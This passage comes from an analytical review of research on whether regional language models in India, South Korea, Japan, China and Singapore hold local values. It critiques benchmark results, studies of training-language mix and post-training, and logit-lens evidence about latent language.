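| Base → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | CulturalBench, India | NormAd, India |
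|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% |

All four Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than their bases, and three of them lost most of their American lean. The claim about the average American doesn't hold here either. Indians and Americans had an average similarity of 0.48 on these questions, and four of the six Indian models were closer to Indians than that. (The researchers picked questions on which the two countries differ, which makes 0.48 an easy figure to beat.)

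The similarity between these models' answers and Indian ones doesn't show that the models absorbed Indian values, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over the options can also score as similar. Indian answers about military rule were spread widely over the five options, including refusal. A model that gave every option the same probability would have a similarity of nearly 0.9 to Indians on that question and roughly 0.6 to Americans. Airavata and Gajendra were close to guessing on the etiquette test, so they may well have been close to guessing about politics too. Comparing each model's most probable answer, as well as the whole spread, would help to show whether the similarity comes from Indian values or from guessing.

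CulturalBench tests knowledge of customs with multiple-choice questions, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey (Hanuman). Every model did better on the 20 American questions than on the 46 Indian ones. GPT-4o got 98 percent of the American questions and 85 percent of the Indian ones right, while Sarvam-M got 87 and 79 percent. The Indian questions might be harder, so the comparison with a base model on the same questions is more informative.

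Sarvam-M's fall from 81 to 79 percent amounts to about one question out of 46. The drop is statistically significant because each model answered every question 120 times, once for each possible order of the options, and the test apparently treats these repeats as separate evidence. Gajendra's loss of 12 points amounts to more than five questions and is harder to dismiss. Only Aryabhatta gained on the Indian questions, again by about one question, and it lost 8 points on the American ones.

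The largest drop came on NormAd, which describes a social situation and asks whether someone behaved acceptably (yes, no or neither). In one of its 29 Indian scenarios, Emily passes the salt at dinner using only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 correctly answered that this was unacceptable, while Sarvam-M answered that it was acceptable. With only the country named, Sarvam-M's accuracy on Indian scenarios was 35 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing, compared with 61 percent for Mistral 3.1. Agarwal and colleagues write that all models did better on American scenarios, but in their table Mistral 3.1 did worse on those, at 56 percent.

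When the prompt stated the relevant rule, so that the models didn't need to know about India, Sarvam-M scored 64 percent on Indian scenarios and Mistral 3.1 scored 78. Sarvam-M also trailed on American scenarios, with 77 percent to Mistral's 88. Sarvam's training therefore seems to have somewhat weakened the model's general ability to apply a rule. That can't fully explain its weaker results on Indian scenarios, because when the prompt named only the country, Sarvam-M did far worse than Mistral 3.1 on Indian scenarios but slightly better on American ones.

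Indian developers often start from a version of the foreign model that has had no post-training, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the resulting models with the foreign company's finished assistant. They argue that this is fair because post-training adds no new facts. That argument works better for facts than for opinions, because post-training can change how a model answers a question about military rule. Some of the differences may therefore come from the two companies' post-training rather than the added Indian text.

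### Adaptation or training from scratch

The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages and added only a little original Hindi, such as 6,000 WikiHow articles. A model trained this way learns to give an English-speaking assistant's answers in Hindi, so it is not very surprising that it did not become more Indian. This result is little evidence of how training on a large body of text by Indian writers would affect a model.

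Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the main problem is a shortage of Indian text in pretraining, which a small amount of translated Hindi can't offset. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they had no pair of models that differed only in the amount of Indian pretraining text. Krutrim-2 is weak evidence about training from scratch, because it is a single model of uncertain origin. They write that it "seems to be" pretrained from scratch by an Indian company, and it was one of the worst at matching Indian opinion, with a similarity of 0.35 to Indians and 0.46 to Americans.

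The study gives good evidence that adapting a small foreign model with mostly translated data doesn't reliably make it more Indian and can damage its existing knowledge of India. This is a narrower question than the study's title suggests.

### Help with writing

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether a regional model makes a difference to users. They recruited 115 Indians through the research site Prolific to write about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email a boss asking for time off. One group wrote without help. The others received optional suggestions as they typed from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian.

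Of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures, 92 percent were not Indian, including pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai. The researchers describe these as Western or globalized, but sushi is Japanese and Yousafzai is Pakistani, so the figure does not measure American influence alone. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

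Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic, with "spices that tell a story" and festivals full of lights and laughter. The model could evidently produce Indian examples but didn't do so by default. Suggesting pizza is somewhat understandable when a writing assistant has no information about the user, but much less so when its developer built it for Indians.

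The researchers then converted the essays to vectors and measured how similar the assisted essays were to unaided ones. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with the instruction added. Sarvam-M's advantage over GPT-4o is statistically significant but small, though it is hard to judge how small because the results don't include how similar the unaided essays were to one another, which would be the natural upper limit.

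### A Korean model that prefers to stay neutral

For South Korea, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote questions for *KorNAT* about issues that Koreans were arguing over. They collected keywords from Korean news and reports on social conflict between August 2022 and July 2023, had GPT-3.5 draft questions from news articles, and paid Korean graduates to revise them twice. They then surveyed 6,174 Koreans, getting about 219 answers to each of 4,000 questions, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, education, income and region.

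Three scores measure how closely a model's answers match Korean public opinion. Suppose 10 percent of Koreans strongly disagree with a statement, 20 percent disagree, 25 percent are neutral, 30 percent agree and 15 percent strongly agree, and a model answers "agree". The first score is the share of people who chose the same option, so the model gets 0.30. The second merges the two degrees of agreement and the two degrees of disagreement, so the model gets 0.45. The third treats "neutral" as the only right answer when neither side has more than half of the public, so the model gets 0.

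The scores for some of the seven models show how much depends on this choice:

| Model | Same option | Same side | Neutral if no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 0.450 | 0.626 | 0.625 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.331 | 0.532 | 0.302 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 0.303 | 0.513 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4 | 0.260 | 0.448 | 0.300 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Naver) | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.414 |
| Llama 2 | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.370 |
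| Always "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.388 |

HyperCLOVA X, the only Korean model, came second to last on the first two scores and first on the third. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to avoid taking sides on divisive topics. A company with mostly Korean customers may have good reason to train a model that way, but it makes the result hard to treat as evidence of Korean values. The model only slightly outscored a program that always answers "neutral". HyperCLOVA X also did best of the seven models on KorNAT's separate test of school knowledge, so knowing a lot about Korea didn't make it more likely to share the majority view.

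To test the score, the researchers showed Koreans pairs of answers, with reasons, from PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which had scored highest and lowest for matching the public's side. A majority preferred PaLM 2's answer on 94 of 100 questions. This supports the measure, although some people may have preferred PaLM 2's answers because they were better written.

Lee and colleagues also asked some models how a person from Korea or the United States would respond. GPT-4's same-side score rose from 0.448 to 0.528 for a Korean but hardly changed for an American, at 0.455, so its answers for the two publics differed somewhat. The published results for HyperCLOVA X and Gemini Pro on this test are nearly identical, including the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error, so the results don't show whether the Korean model could predict Koreans' views and merely avoided taking a side.

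All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares newer ones by having LG's EXAONE and Google's Gemini play many individual Koreans, then checking the answers against a national survey of media use. EXAONE was closer on behaviour, with an average error of 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points when any one item was left out, compared with 13.7 to 18.9 for Gemini. On attitudes to new technology, measured on a five-point scale, the two models' errors were about equal (0.380 and 0.373 points), but EXAONE's answers were too enthusiastic and Gemini's too reserved.

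The same comparison also covers which attitudes go together in the same person, which is closer to a cultural framework. The pattern of links between attitudes among EXAONE's simulated Koreans correlated at 0.35 with the pattern among real Koreans, compared with 0.01 for Gemini's. EXAONE also reproduced 85 percent of the variation between people, compared with Gemini's 71 percent. These results modestly favour the Korean model, but on another measure its links were further from the survey's than Gemini's were. The comparison also concerns streaming habits, which are quite different from views on family or authority.

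### Cultural understanding, according to the developers

Korean developers make stronger claims than these results support. According to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), test scores suggest that Naver's model has "internalized" Korean social and cultural context. The tests cover professional knowledge, cultural common sense and grammar. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) lists a similar set for another Naver model, including the national college entrance exam and medical questions. In *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), the telecoms company KT reports comparable tests, three of which it built itself. HyperCLOVA X's results on KorNAT show that a high score on such tests doesn't predict a model's opinions.

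Knowledge of everyday customs can also be patchy. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), human evaluators found an error in the output of a small EXAONE 3 model, which advised guests to wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a blind comparison between Solar Open 2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar Open 2 gave the preferred answer on 44.1 percent of turns and DeepSeek on 26.6 percent. The margins were widest for alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage argues that a fluent model can still be "defaulting to a foreign frame" in these areas, for instance when it decides which view of a contested Korean issue deserves consideration. On Upstage's Korean benchmarks, however, the two models were almost level, at 85.4 and 84.9.

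The company that ran this test also built the winning model, Solar Open 2, and decided what counts as a good Korean answer. The result would be good evidence of a difference in framework if an independent group repeated it. Solar Open 2's most decisive wins came where the other answer contained a factual error or was garbled, so they may not reflect a difference in values.

### Japan, South Korea, China and Singapore compared

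*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest human data, a collection called Re³Culture. Its tables list 924 participants: 210 from China, 186 each from Japan and South Korea, and 342 from Singapore. The researchers screened participants on nationality and other criteria, including how long they had lived in the country, what language they mainly spoke and which culture they identified with.

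Participants first filled in a 21-item version of the Schwartz questionnaire and a Hofstede survey. They then chose topics and wrote 21,631 rules of behaviour for them. Finally, they picked realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive for their culture. For each of 6,402 situations, they ranked the values that should decide the matter and wrote an answer, once for what their community expects and once for what they personally believe. This design shows much more about people's reasons than KorNAT and the Pew survey, which record only which answer a person chose.

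The researchers used the Schwartz questionnaire to score each person on ten basic values, with the same subtraction step as Haslett and colleagues. They measured the distance between two groups as the average gap across the ten values. Countries differed by 0.354 on average, and demographic groups within a country by 0.306. A model that matches "Korean values" may therefore match young Koreans but differ from older ones by nearly as much as one country differs from another.

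Yao and colleagues then had three kinds of models answer the same questions. The general models were recent and included GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The regional models were LLM-jp-4 and a Swallow model for Japan, EXAONE 4.5 and A.X 4.0 Light for South Korea, and SEA-LION for Singapore. The third kind were 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers fine-tuned separately for each country on six existing collections of cultural data. Some of these collections were tiny, such as the World Values Survey, which supplied 258 training examples for Japan and 256 for South Korea.

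Without a persona, the models matched the four populations poorly. Telling them to answer as a member of the culture helped in all three groups, but a small random sample of people from the country was still a much better guide to its values. Yao and colleagues draw this conclusion for all three groups alike and claim no advantage for regional models. The persona's benefit is a little uncertain because the analysis compares English answers without a persona to local-language answers with one (except in Singapore). On open questions, the persona did not help consistently.

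Simulated people varied less than real ones, and their answers resembled those of adults under 45 more than those of older people. In nearly every case, the answers were closer to what participants believed their community expects than to what participants themselves valued. This fits the earlier evidence that a persona prompt brings out a model's picture of a nationality, which seems to be true of domestic models as well as foreign ones.

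The design isn't ideal for testing whether regional development helps. The regional models are much smaller than the leading general ones, so a Japanese model might do worse because it is small. Swallow is built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS and SEA-LION on Qwen, but the general models tested don't include either base model at the same size. Comparing Swallow with the original GPT-OSS model of the same size on the answers of the 186 Japanese participants would isolate the effect of Japanese training. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison for India.

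Re³Culture also gives reasons to doubt evidence from value questionnaires. A participant's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Priorities also depended heavily on the topic. Averaged over the four countries, conformity outranked self-direction on law and justice (0.201 against 0.153), while self-direction was far ahead on personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). A model could therefore match Koreans' answers on the Schwartz questionnaire and still give advice that few Koreans would give.

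Yao and colleagues also examined preference tests, using PRISM, an existing collection of conversations in which people chose between answers from different models. Even in conversations about values and controversies, only 11.4 percent of users' explanations for their choices mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. Upstage's Korean comparison should be less dominated by helpfulness because it has separate criteria for alignment and honesty. But developers who simply collect local users' preferences will mostly teach a model to be helpful.

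### Which models could settle the question

Models that local developers pretrained themselves are the best candidates for a fair test. Agarwal and colleagues note that they had no Indian model as large as the leading global ones to include, and they didn't include Sarvam's later 105-billion-parameter model. Re³Culture omits A.X K1 and K-EXAONE, and the older A.X 4.0 line it includes started from Qwen. EXAONE 4.5 and LLM-jp-4 come closer to a fair test because their developers run their own pretraining. LLM-jp is more useful because its corpus is public and an earlier version of its training mixture was roughly half Japanese. If LLM-jp-4 were no closer to the Japanese participants than a global model of equal size, a shortage of Japanese text would be an unlikely explanation.

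## What experiments on training data and model internals show

Comparisons of finished models can't isolate the effect of training text, because the models also differ in size, tokenizer and post-training. Even when a Chinese and an American model agree, similar post-training may have offset differences caused by their training text.

The comparison of Indian models with their base models was close to a controlled experiment, but the Indian developers changed both the training text and the post-training. A full test would pretrain two large models on equal amounts of text, one mostly English and one mostly Chinese, post-train them identically, and ask both about values. That would be very expensive, so researchers have instead used existing models that happen to match well, models small enough to train by the dozen, or checkpoints, which are copies of a model that some developers publish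 from successive stages of training.

### The same pictures, with more Chinese text behind them

*See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024) uses two unusually well-matched language models, Meta's Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, from the Chinese company Baichuan. Both have a version with 7 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2's text was mostly English, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mix of English and Chinese.

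The researchers turned each language model into a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They connected it to an image encoder, a program that turns a picture into vectors, and trained the combination on about 595,000 captioned images and 158,000 instructions. This short final stage of training is called fusion. They ran it three times for each language model, once with English text, once with a machine translation of that text into Chinese, and once with half of each. The encoder, the images and the meaning of the text were the same for both language models.

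Images suit this research question because a picture stays the same when the language of the prompt changes. In one test, the models had to name household objects in photographs from homes around the world. In another, they answered multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as identifying a food (youtiao, a Chinese fried dough stick). In the third, they had to say which emotion a painting evokes. This test drew on a collection of 80,000 artworks that English and Chinese speakers had labelled, and the researchers kept only the works on which at least three of the five speakers of a language agreed. For some paintings, English speakers reported a positive emotion and Chinese speakers a negative one, or the reverse.

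Their measure of bias is a ratio:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{M(\text{Western items})}{M(\text{East Asian items})}$$

M is accuracy or a similar score. A model that gets 60 percent of the Western items and 40 percent of the East Asian items right has a bias of 1.5, and a model that does equally well on both has a bias of 1. These are the main results, with fusion text and prompts in the same language:

| Test | Language | Built on Llama 2 | Built on Baichuan 2 |
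|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs, China only | Chinese | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Questions about photographs, wider East Asia | Chinese | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| Emotions in art, all works | Chinese | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Emotions in art, opposite reactions | Chinese | 2.47 | 1.23 |
| Emotions in art, all works | English | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Emotions in art, opposite reactions | English | 3.45 | 2.71 |

More Chinese text in pretraining reduced the bias, most of all on the paintings where the two groups felt differently. Prompting in Chinese alone reduced it much less. In the model built on Llama 2, switching to Chinese hardly changed the bias on questions about photographs and lowered the bias on all artworks only from 2.20 to 1.82. In the model built on Baichuan 2, the same switch lowered the artwork bias from 1.98 to 1.16. Llama 2 could write fluent Chinese, but it had been trained on too little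 Chinese text to predict how Chinese speakers would react to a painting. Chinese prompts also reduced Western bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons across the six existing vision-language models that the researchers tested first.

The English rows are more surprising because neither the prompts nor the fusion text contained any Chinese. The difference therefore had to come from the language models themselves. A likely explanation is that a bilingual model uses the same parameters for both languages, so associations learned from Chinese text can influence which English word it chooses.

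This effect is fragile. When the fusion text was half English and half Chinese, the bias with English prompts, measured on all artworks, rose to 2.65 for the Llama 2 version and 3.40 for the Baichuan 2 version, so the model with more Chinese in its pretraining was now the more Western one. Ananthram and colleagues suggest that bilingual fusion ties each prompt language more closely to the outlook of its speakers, especially for English. If so, pretraining determines which associations a model can use, but a far smaller amount of later training can determine when it uses them.

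The ratio can also fall because a model gets worse at Western items, even if it gets no better at East Asian ones. If its scores fell from 60 to 42 percent on Western items and from 40 to 36 percent on East Asian ones, the bias would drop from 1.5 to 1.17. The researchers had a fair reason to use a ratio, since the two language models are good at different tasks, but a lower bias doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of East Asia. The models are also imperfectly matched, because both were finished chat models and Baichuan's own post-training could be responsible for part of the effect.

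Even so, this is probably the best evidence that the language mix in pretraining affects more than a model's knowledge of facts. Judging whether a painting is peaceful or sad relies more on habits of interpretation than recognizing a dough stick does, though it is still quite different from holding a view about what children owe their parents.

### What a second language does to English concepts

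Researchers can remove the remaining differences between companies by training models from scratch, which is affordable when the models are small. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Some learned only English, and the others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese but not Korean, Japanese or Hindi.

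Two models trained separately use different coordinates, so their vectors can't be compared directly. The researchers took 3,000 common English words and found the rotation that best maps one model's vectors for them onto the other's. Then they tested 1,000 different concepts, from areas such as family, food, religion and law, on 50 contrasts such as red and white or individual and collective. A contrast is a direction u in the model's space that points from one word of the pair to the other, and the position of a concept w along it is the inner product of u with the concept's vector x. The disagreement between models A and B on one contrast is the average difference in position over all N concepts:

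$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\left|\langle x_w^{A},u^{A}\rangle-\langle x_w^{B},u^{B}\rangle\right|$$

To estimate the effect of a second language, Mukherjee and colleagues take the difference between an English-only model and a bilingual one, then subtract the average disagreement between English-only models. They subtract this because two models with the same training recipe end up slightly different if they start from different random numbers. As an invented example, suppose "wedding dress" is 0.6 of the way from red to white in an English-only model and 0.2 in a bilingual one, a difference of 0.4. If English-only models disagree by 0.1 on average, the second language accounts for the remaining 0.3.

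The bilingual models could also have differed from the English-only models because they had seen less English. In one comparison, both models received about 50 million tokens of English, and the bilingual model received another 50 million in its second language. The median excess over ordinary variation was 0.16 when the models trained on the same English documents and 0.18 when they trained on different ones. In another comparison, both models received about 100 million tokens in total, so the English-only model saw twice as much English. The median excess rose to 0.53 with shared documents and 0.32 with separate ones. Part of this increase may reflect the amount of English, but a difference remained in every comparison. It was greatest in the middle layers and had appeared by the first checkpoint, after 500 of 3,000 training steps.

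These numbers have no natural unit, so it is hard to say whether 0.18 is a lot. The study also compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours. The vectors with an average excess of 0.386 on the contrasts had an excess of only 0.015 on this measure, so the concepts had moved along the contrasts but still had mostly the same neighbours.

The main measure also counts movement in either direction, so the overall result would be the same whether Chinese text moved "wedding dress" toward red, the traditional colour for a Chinese bride, or away from it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. The second language may bring in different associations, or the two languages may have to share a small model's limited capacity. Training one group of models on English text translated into Chinese, and another on text by Chinese writers, would help to separate the effect of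 the language from that of its content. The study looked only at internal vectors, so it doesn't show whether the models' answers would differ.

### When a difference is only a mistake

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) compared separate models for English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese with XLM-R, a single model trained on many languages. To get a moral score, they put verbs with good and bad connotations into questions such as "Should I…?", turned the questions into vectors, and found the direction along which the vectors varied most. This direction ran from bad to good, so they could score any short sentence by its position along it.

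If a multilingual model imposes English norms on other languages, moral scores in those languages should correlate more strongly with English scores inside that model than across separate models for each language. For German, the correlation was 0.95 inside the multilingual model XLM-R and 0.89 across separate models. The difference was smaller for Chinese (0.94 and 0.91). For Arabic the correlation was the same in both cases, and for Czech it was slightly lower inside XLM-R. Agreement between languages was almost complete in a model trained on pairs of translated sentences, as it was in the same researchers' other comparison of moral scores.

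Some of the moral differences were errors. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a positive score of 0.65, presumably because "Gift" looks like the English word, and it scored the German for "I'll strangle you!" at 0.90. The German-only model correctly gave both phrases negative scores. Hämmerl and colleagues also scored the statements in an earlier version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and neither XLM-R nor the separate models reproduced the pattern of people's answers in any of the countries they studied.

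Current models make far fewer such mistakes in major languages, but the lesson still applies to newer experiments. A Chinese-trained model can differ from an English-trained one without having become more Chinese. Ananthram and colleagues could conclude that theirs had become more Chinese because they had labels from Chinese speakers, but Mukherjee and colleagues had no human answers to compare with.

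### What developers gain from adding regional text

Developers who add local material usually want better scores on tests of local knowledge. An Alibaba team did this for a family of multilingual models, and *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller trial run. The team selected web pages with a lot of cultural content, generated multiple-choice questions about regional topics, and added both to a 10-billion-token training stage for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model's score rose from 62.3 to 63.5 percent on INCLUDE, a multilingual test of regional knowledge, from 60.1 to 61.2 on an Indonesian test, and from 60.1 to 64.0 on a Turkish one.

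These gains are small, and some of the improvement may come from practice, because the added data included questions in the same format as the tests. The trial didn't measure values. It tested whether the model got more Turkish exam questions right, which is often what developers mean when they report a "cultural" improvement.

Fine-tuning on existing local datasets has less predictable effects. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models separately on each of 9 to 13 datasets in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The datasets ranged from exam questions to social media posts. They looked for properties of a dataset, such as the variety of its vocabulary, that predicted how well the resulting model did on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms. No property predicted performance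 consistently across models and languages.

In Japanese, for instance, one combination of properties had a correlation of 0.73 with Llama's results on a Hofstede survey, while another had a correlation of −0.68 with Mistral's results on a knowledge test. Three combinations of properties, three models and seven tests give 63 such correlations, each based on only ten Japanese datasets, and about three would look significant by chance. The model listed as DeepSeek is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's answers. The study's useful result is that a developer can't assume a dataset which makes one model more Japanese will do the same for another.

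### Supervised tuning and the loss of disagreement

Post-training can override what a model learned from all this text. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one model through post-training to see at which stage its answers change. The study started with the pretrained version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The research institute AI2 had turned this model into an assistant called Tulu 3 and published a checkpoint after each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

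Ziaei gave every checkpoint 10,000 tasks based on real participants in the World Values Survey. Each task described a person in about 60 words, including age, country, religion and general outlook, and asked for that person's answer to one of six questions. The participants came from twelve countries, among them China but not Japan, South Korea or India. For each country and question, Ziaei compared the standard deviation of the model's answers with that of the real ones:

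$$\sigma_r=\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{people}}}$$

A value of 1 means the simulated people disagree with one another as much as the real people do, and 0 means they all give the same answer. The last row of the table shows a version that Ziaei trained further on real survey answers to other questions.

| Stage | Correct answers | Spread, 5 Western countries | Spread, 7 other countries |
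|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained, plus survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The disagreement is lost in the first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, which cut the overall ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and barely improved accuracy. The later stages didn't restore it. Before post-training, the model treated Western and other countries alike, but afterwards it made Nigerians or Indonesians seem much more uniform than Germans.

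Training on survey answers made the model more accurate and its answers more uniform, because the safest guess about a person is usually the majority view. The ordinary checkpoints did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer to each question, which would be right 52.6 percent of the time. Making the model choose its words more randomly didn't help. At the highest setting Ziaei tried, the survey-trained version's ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

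One of the six questions is whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained model and GPT-4o both answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, whatever their country. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Most people would want an assistant to give 1 as its own view, but it is wrong as a prediction of what Kenyans say. Post-training seems to make it hard for a model to separate its own view from its prediction of other people's answers.

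The ratio measures disagreement within each country, although Ziaei describes the result as a loss of cross-cultural variance. It doesn't show that the countries' average answers moved closer together or toward American ones. The effect also varies a lot by country. After training on survey answers, the ratio was 0.60 for China, not far below 0.73 for the United States, but 0.11 for Nigeria.

Some of the lost spread was probably noise, since the pretrained model's answers varied more than people's do. Part of the drop could also come from the format, because the pretrained model received its tasks as plain text to continue, while the later checkpoints received them as a chat. A score of 1 isn't a realistic aim for a predictor, because two people with the same 60-word description often disagree. Ziaei calculates that the best possible single guess for each description would preserve only about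 0.31 of the real spread on average. The Chinese figure is well above the corresponding value of 0.26, but the figures for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are below theirs, so the model's answers for those countries varied less than the descriptions would have justified.

With these reservations, the experiment helps explain why some earlier results put nearly all the probability on one answer, such as the 98 percent that Sarvam-M gave to a single answer about military rule. A large Chinese or Hindi corpus contains people arguing on both sides of most questions. If a developer then trains the model on example answers with one consistent tone and outlook, its replies may show much less of that disagreement. The size of the effect depends on the model. In Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, the gap between Western and other countries never exceeded 0.08, though its predictions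 before any survey training were also much less accurate than Tulu's.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

Another way to look for a framework is to examine a model's internal computations as it processes text. People often say that a model trained mostly on English "thinks in English" even when it answers in Chinese. Researchers can test a limited version of this idea with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020.

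Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then adds something to the vector, based partly on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. A close match gives a token a high score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

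The vector has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can take it out early and apply the last step to it as if the model had already finished. If h is the vector after layer j, and u is the stored vector for token t, the lens gives

$$P_j(t)=\frac{e^{\langle u_t,h_j\rangle}}{\sum_s e^{\langle u_s,h_j\rangle}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "flower" scores 4 at some layer and the Chinese character for flower scores 2, the lens makes the English word e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The result is a best guess for each layer, and one can follow how it changes on the way through the model.

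In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens on Llama 2, whose pretraining text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" with its translation left blank. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read off the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent at each layer.

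In the first 40 of the 80 layers in the largest version of Llama 2, both words were unlikely, and the lens gave almost every token in the vocabulary a similar probability. The English "flower" was more likely than the Chinese character from about layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese character became more likely only in the last ten layers. The prompt didn't contain the English word, and the task didn't require it. Researchers call a language that appears in this way a model's latent language.

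Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, rather than translating the French into English and then the English into Chinese. In these layers, most of the vector pointed in directions that have little to do with any token, so the lens could not detect it. They think this part holds the meaning, the context and the language to answer in. On their account, the English word ranks highest in the middle layers because the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

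The detour was also weaker when the task was to repeat a Chinese word, with the Chinese token rising together with the English one. In Russian, the English version still came first. The researchers suspect that the tokenizer matters, because all the Chinese words were single tokens but only 13 percent of the Russian words were.

If the lean toward English comes from English training text, changing the mix of languages should weaken it. In 2024 Zhong and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two Japanese models: Swallow, which adds Japanese pretraining to an English-centred model, and LLM-jp, which was trained on a balanced mix of English and Japanese from the start. Llama 2's middle layers showed only English, while those of the Japanese models showed both languages, and the language of the answer affected which was stronger.

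Ananthram and colleagues found much the same in their vision-language models. They applied the lens to paintings that English and Chinese speakers had reacted to in opposite ways. The middle layers of the Llama 2 version produced only English words, even after the researchers had trained it to answer in Chinese. The Baichuan 2 version produced words in both languages, and these were closer to the reasons Chinese speakers had written for their reactions. This similarity is more informative than the language of the words alone because it connects the model's internals with what people said. It is also consistent with the Baichuan 2 version's outputs, which had less Western bias.

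A model's latent language is still weak evidence of its latent values. The lens can only produce words from the vocabulary, and a word reveals little about the associations the model attaches to it. If the English word "duty" appears in the middle layers while a model answers a Korean question about ageing parents, the model could be using an American idea of duty, a Korean one, or a mixture. A model could also represent an American assumption in Japanese words.

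Questions on which two cultures differ are therefore more useful than a word like "flower". The Japanese school year begins in April, while most American schools start in August or September. If the lens showed "September" in the model's middle layers during a Japanese question about the start of the school year, the model would be representing an American fact, not just a Japanese fact in English. This would still be evidence about knowledge rather than values. The word may also have no influence on the answer. To find out, researchers must change the vector and see whether the output changes, as Zhou and colleagues did with the names of capitals.

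### Did Chinese models copy American values?

Haslett and colleagues suggested that Chinese models might lean toward American answers partly because their developers trained them on the outputs of American models. This explanation requires that Chinese developers used such outputs, that training on them can pass opinions from one model to another, and that the effect is large enough to matter. The evidence for each of these claims differs in kind.

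Claims that the best-known companies trained on the outputs of American models are mostly unproven. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, but it didn't publish evidence that outsiders could check. Even if the accusation is correct, those outputs probably contained few opinions about family or religion, because developers mostly want a stronger model's solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

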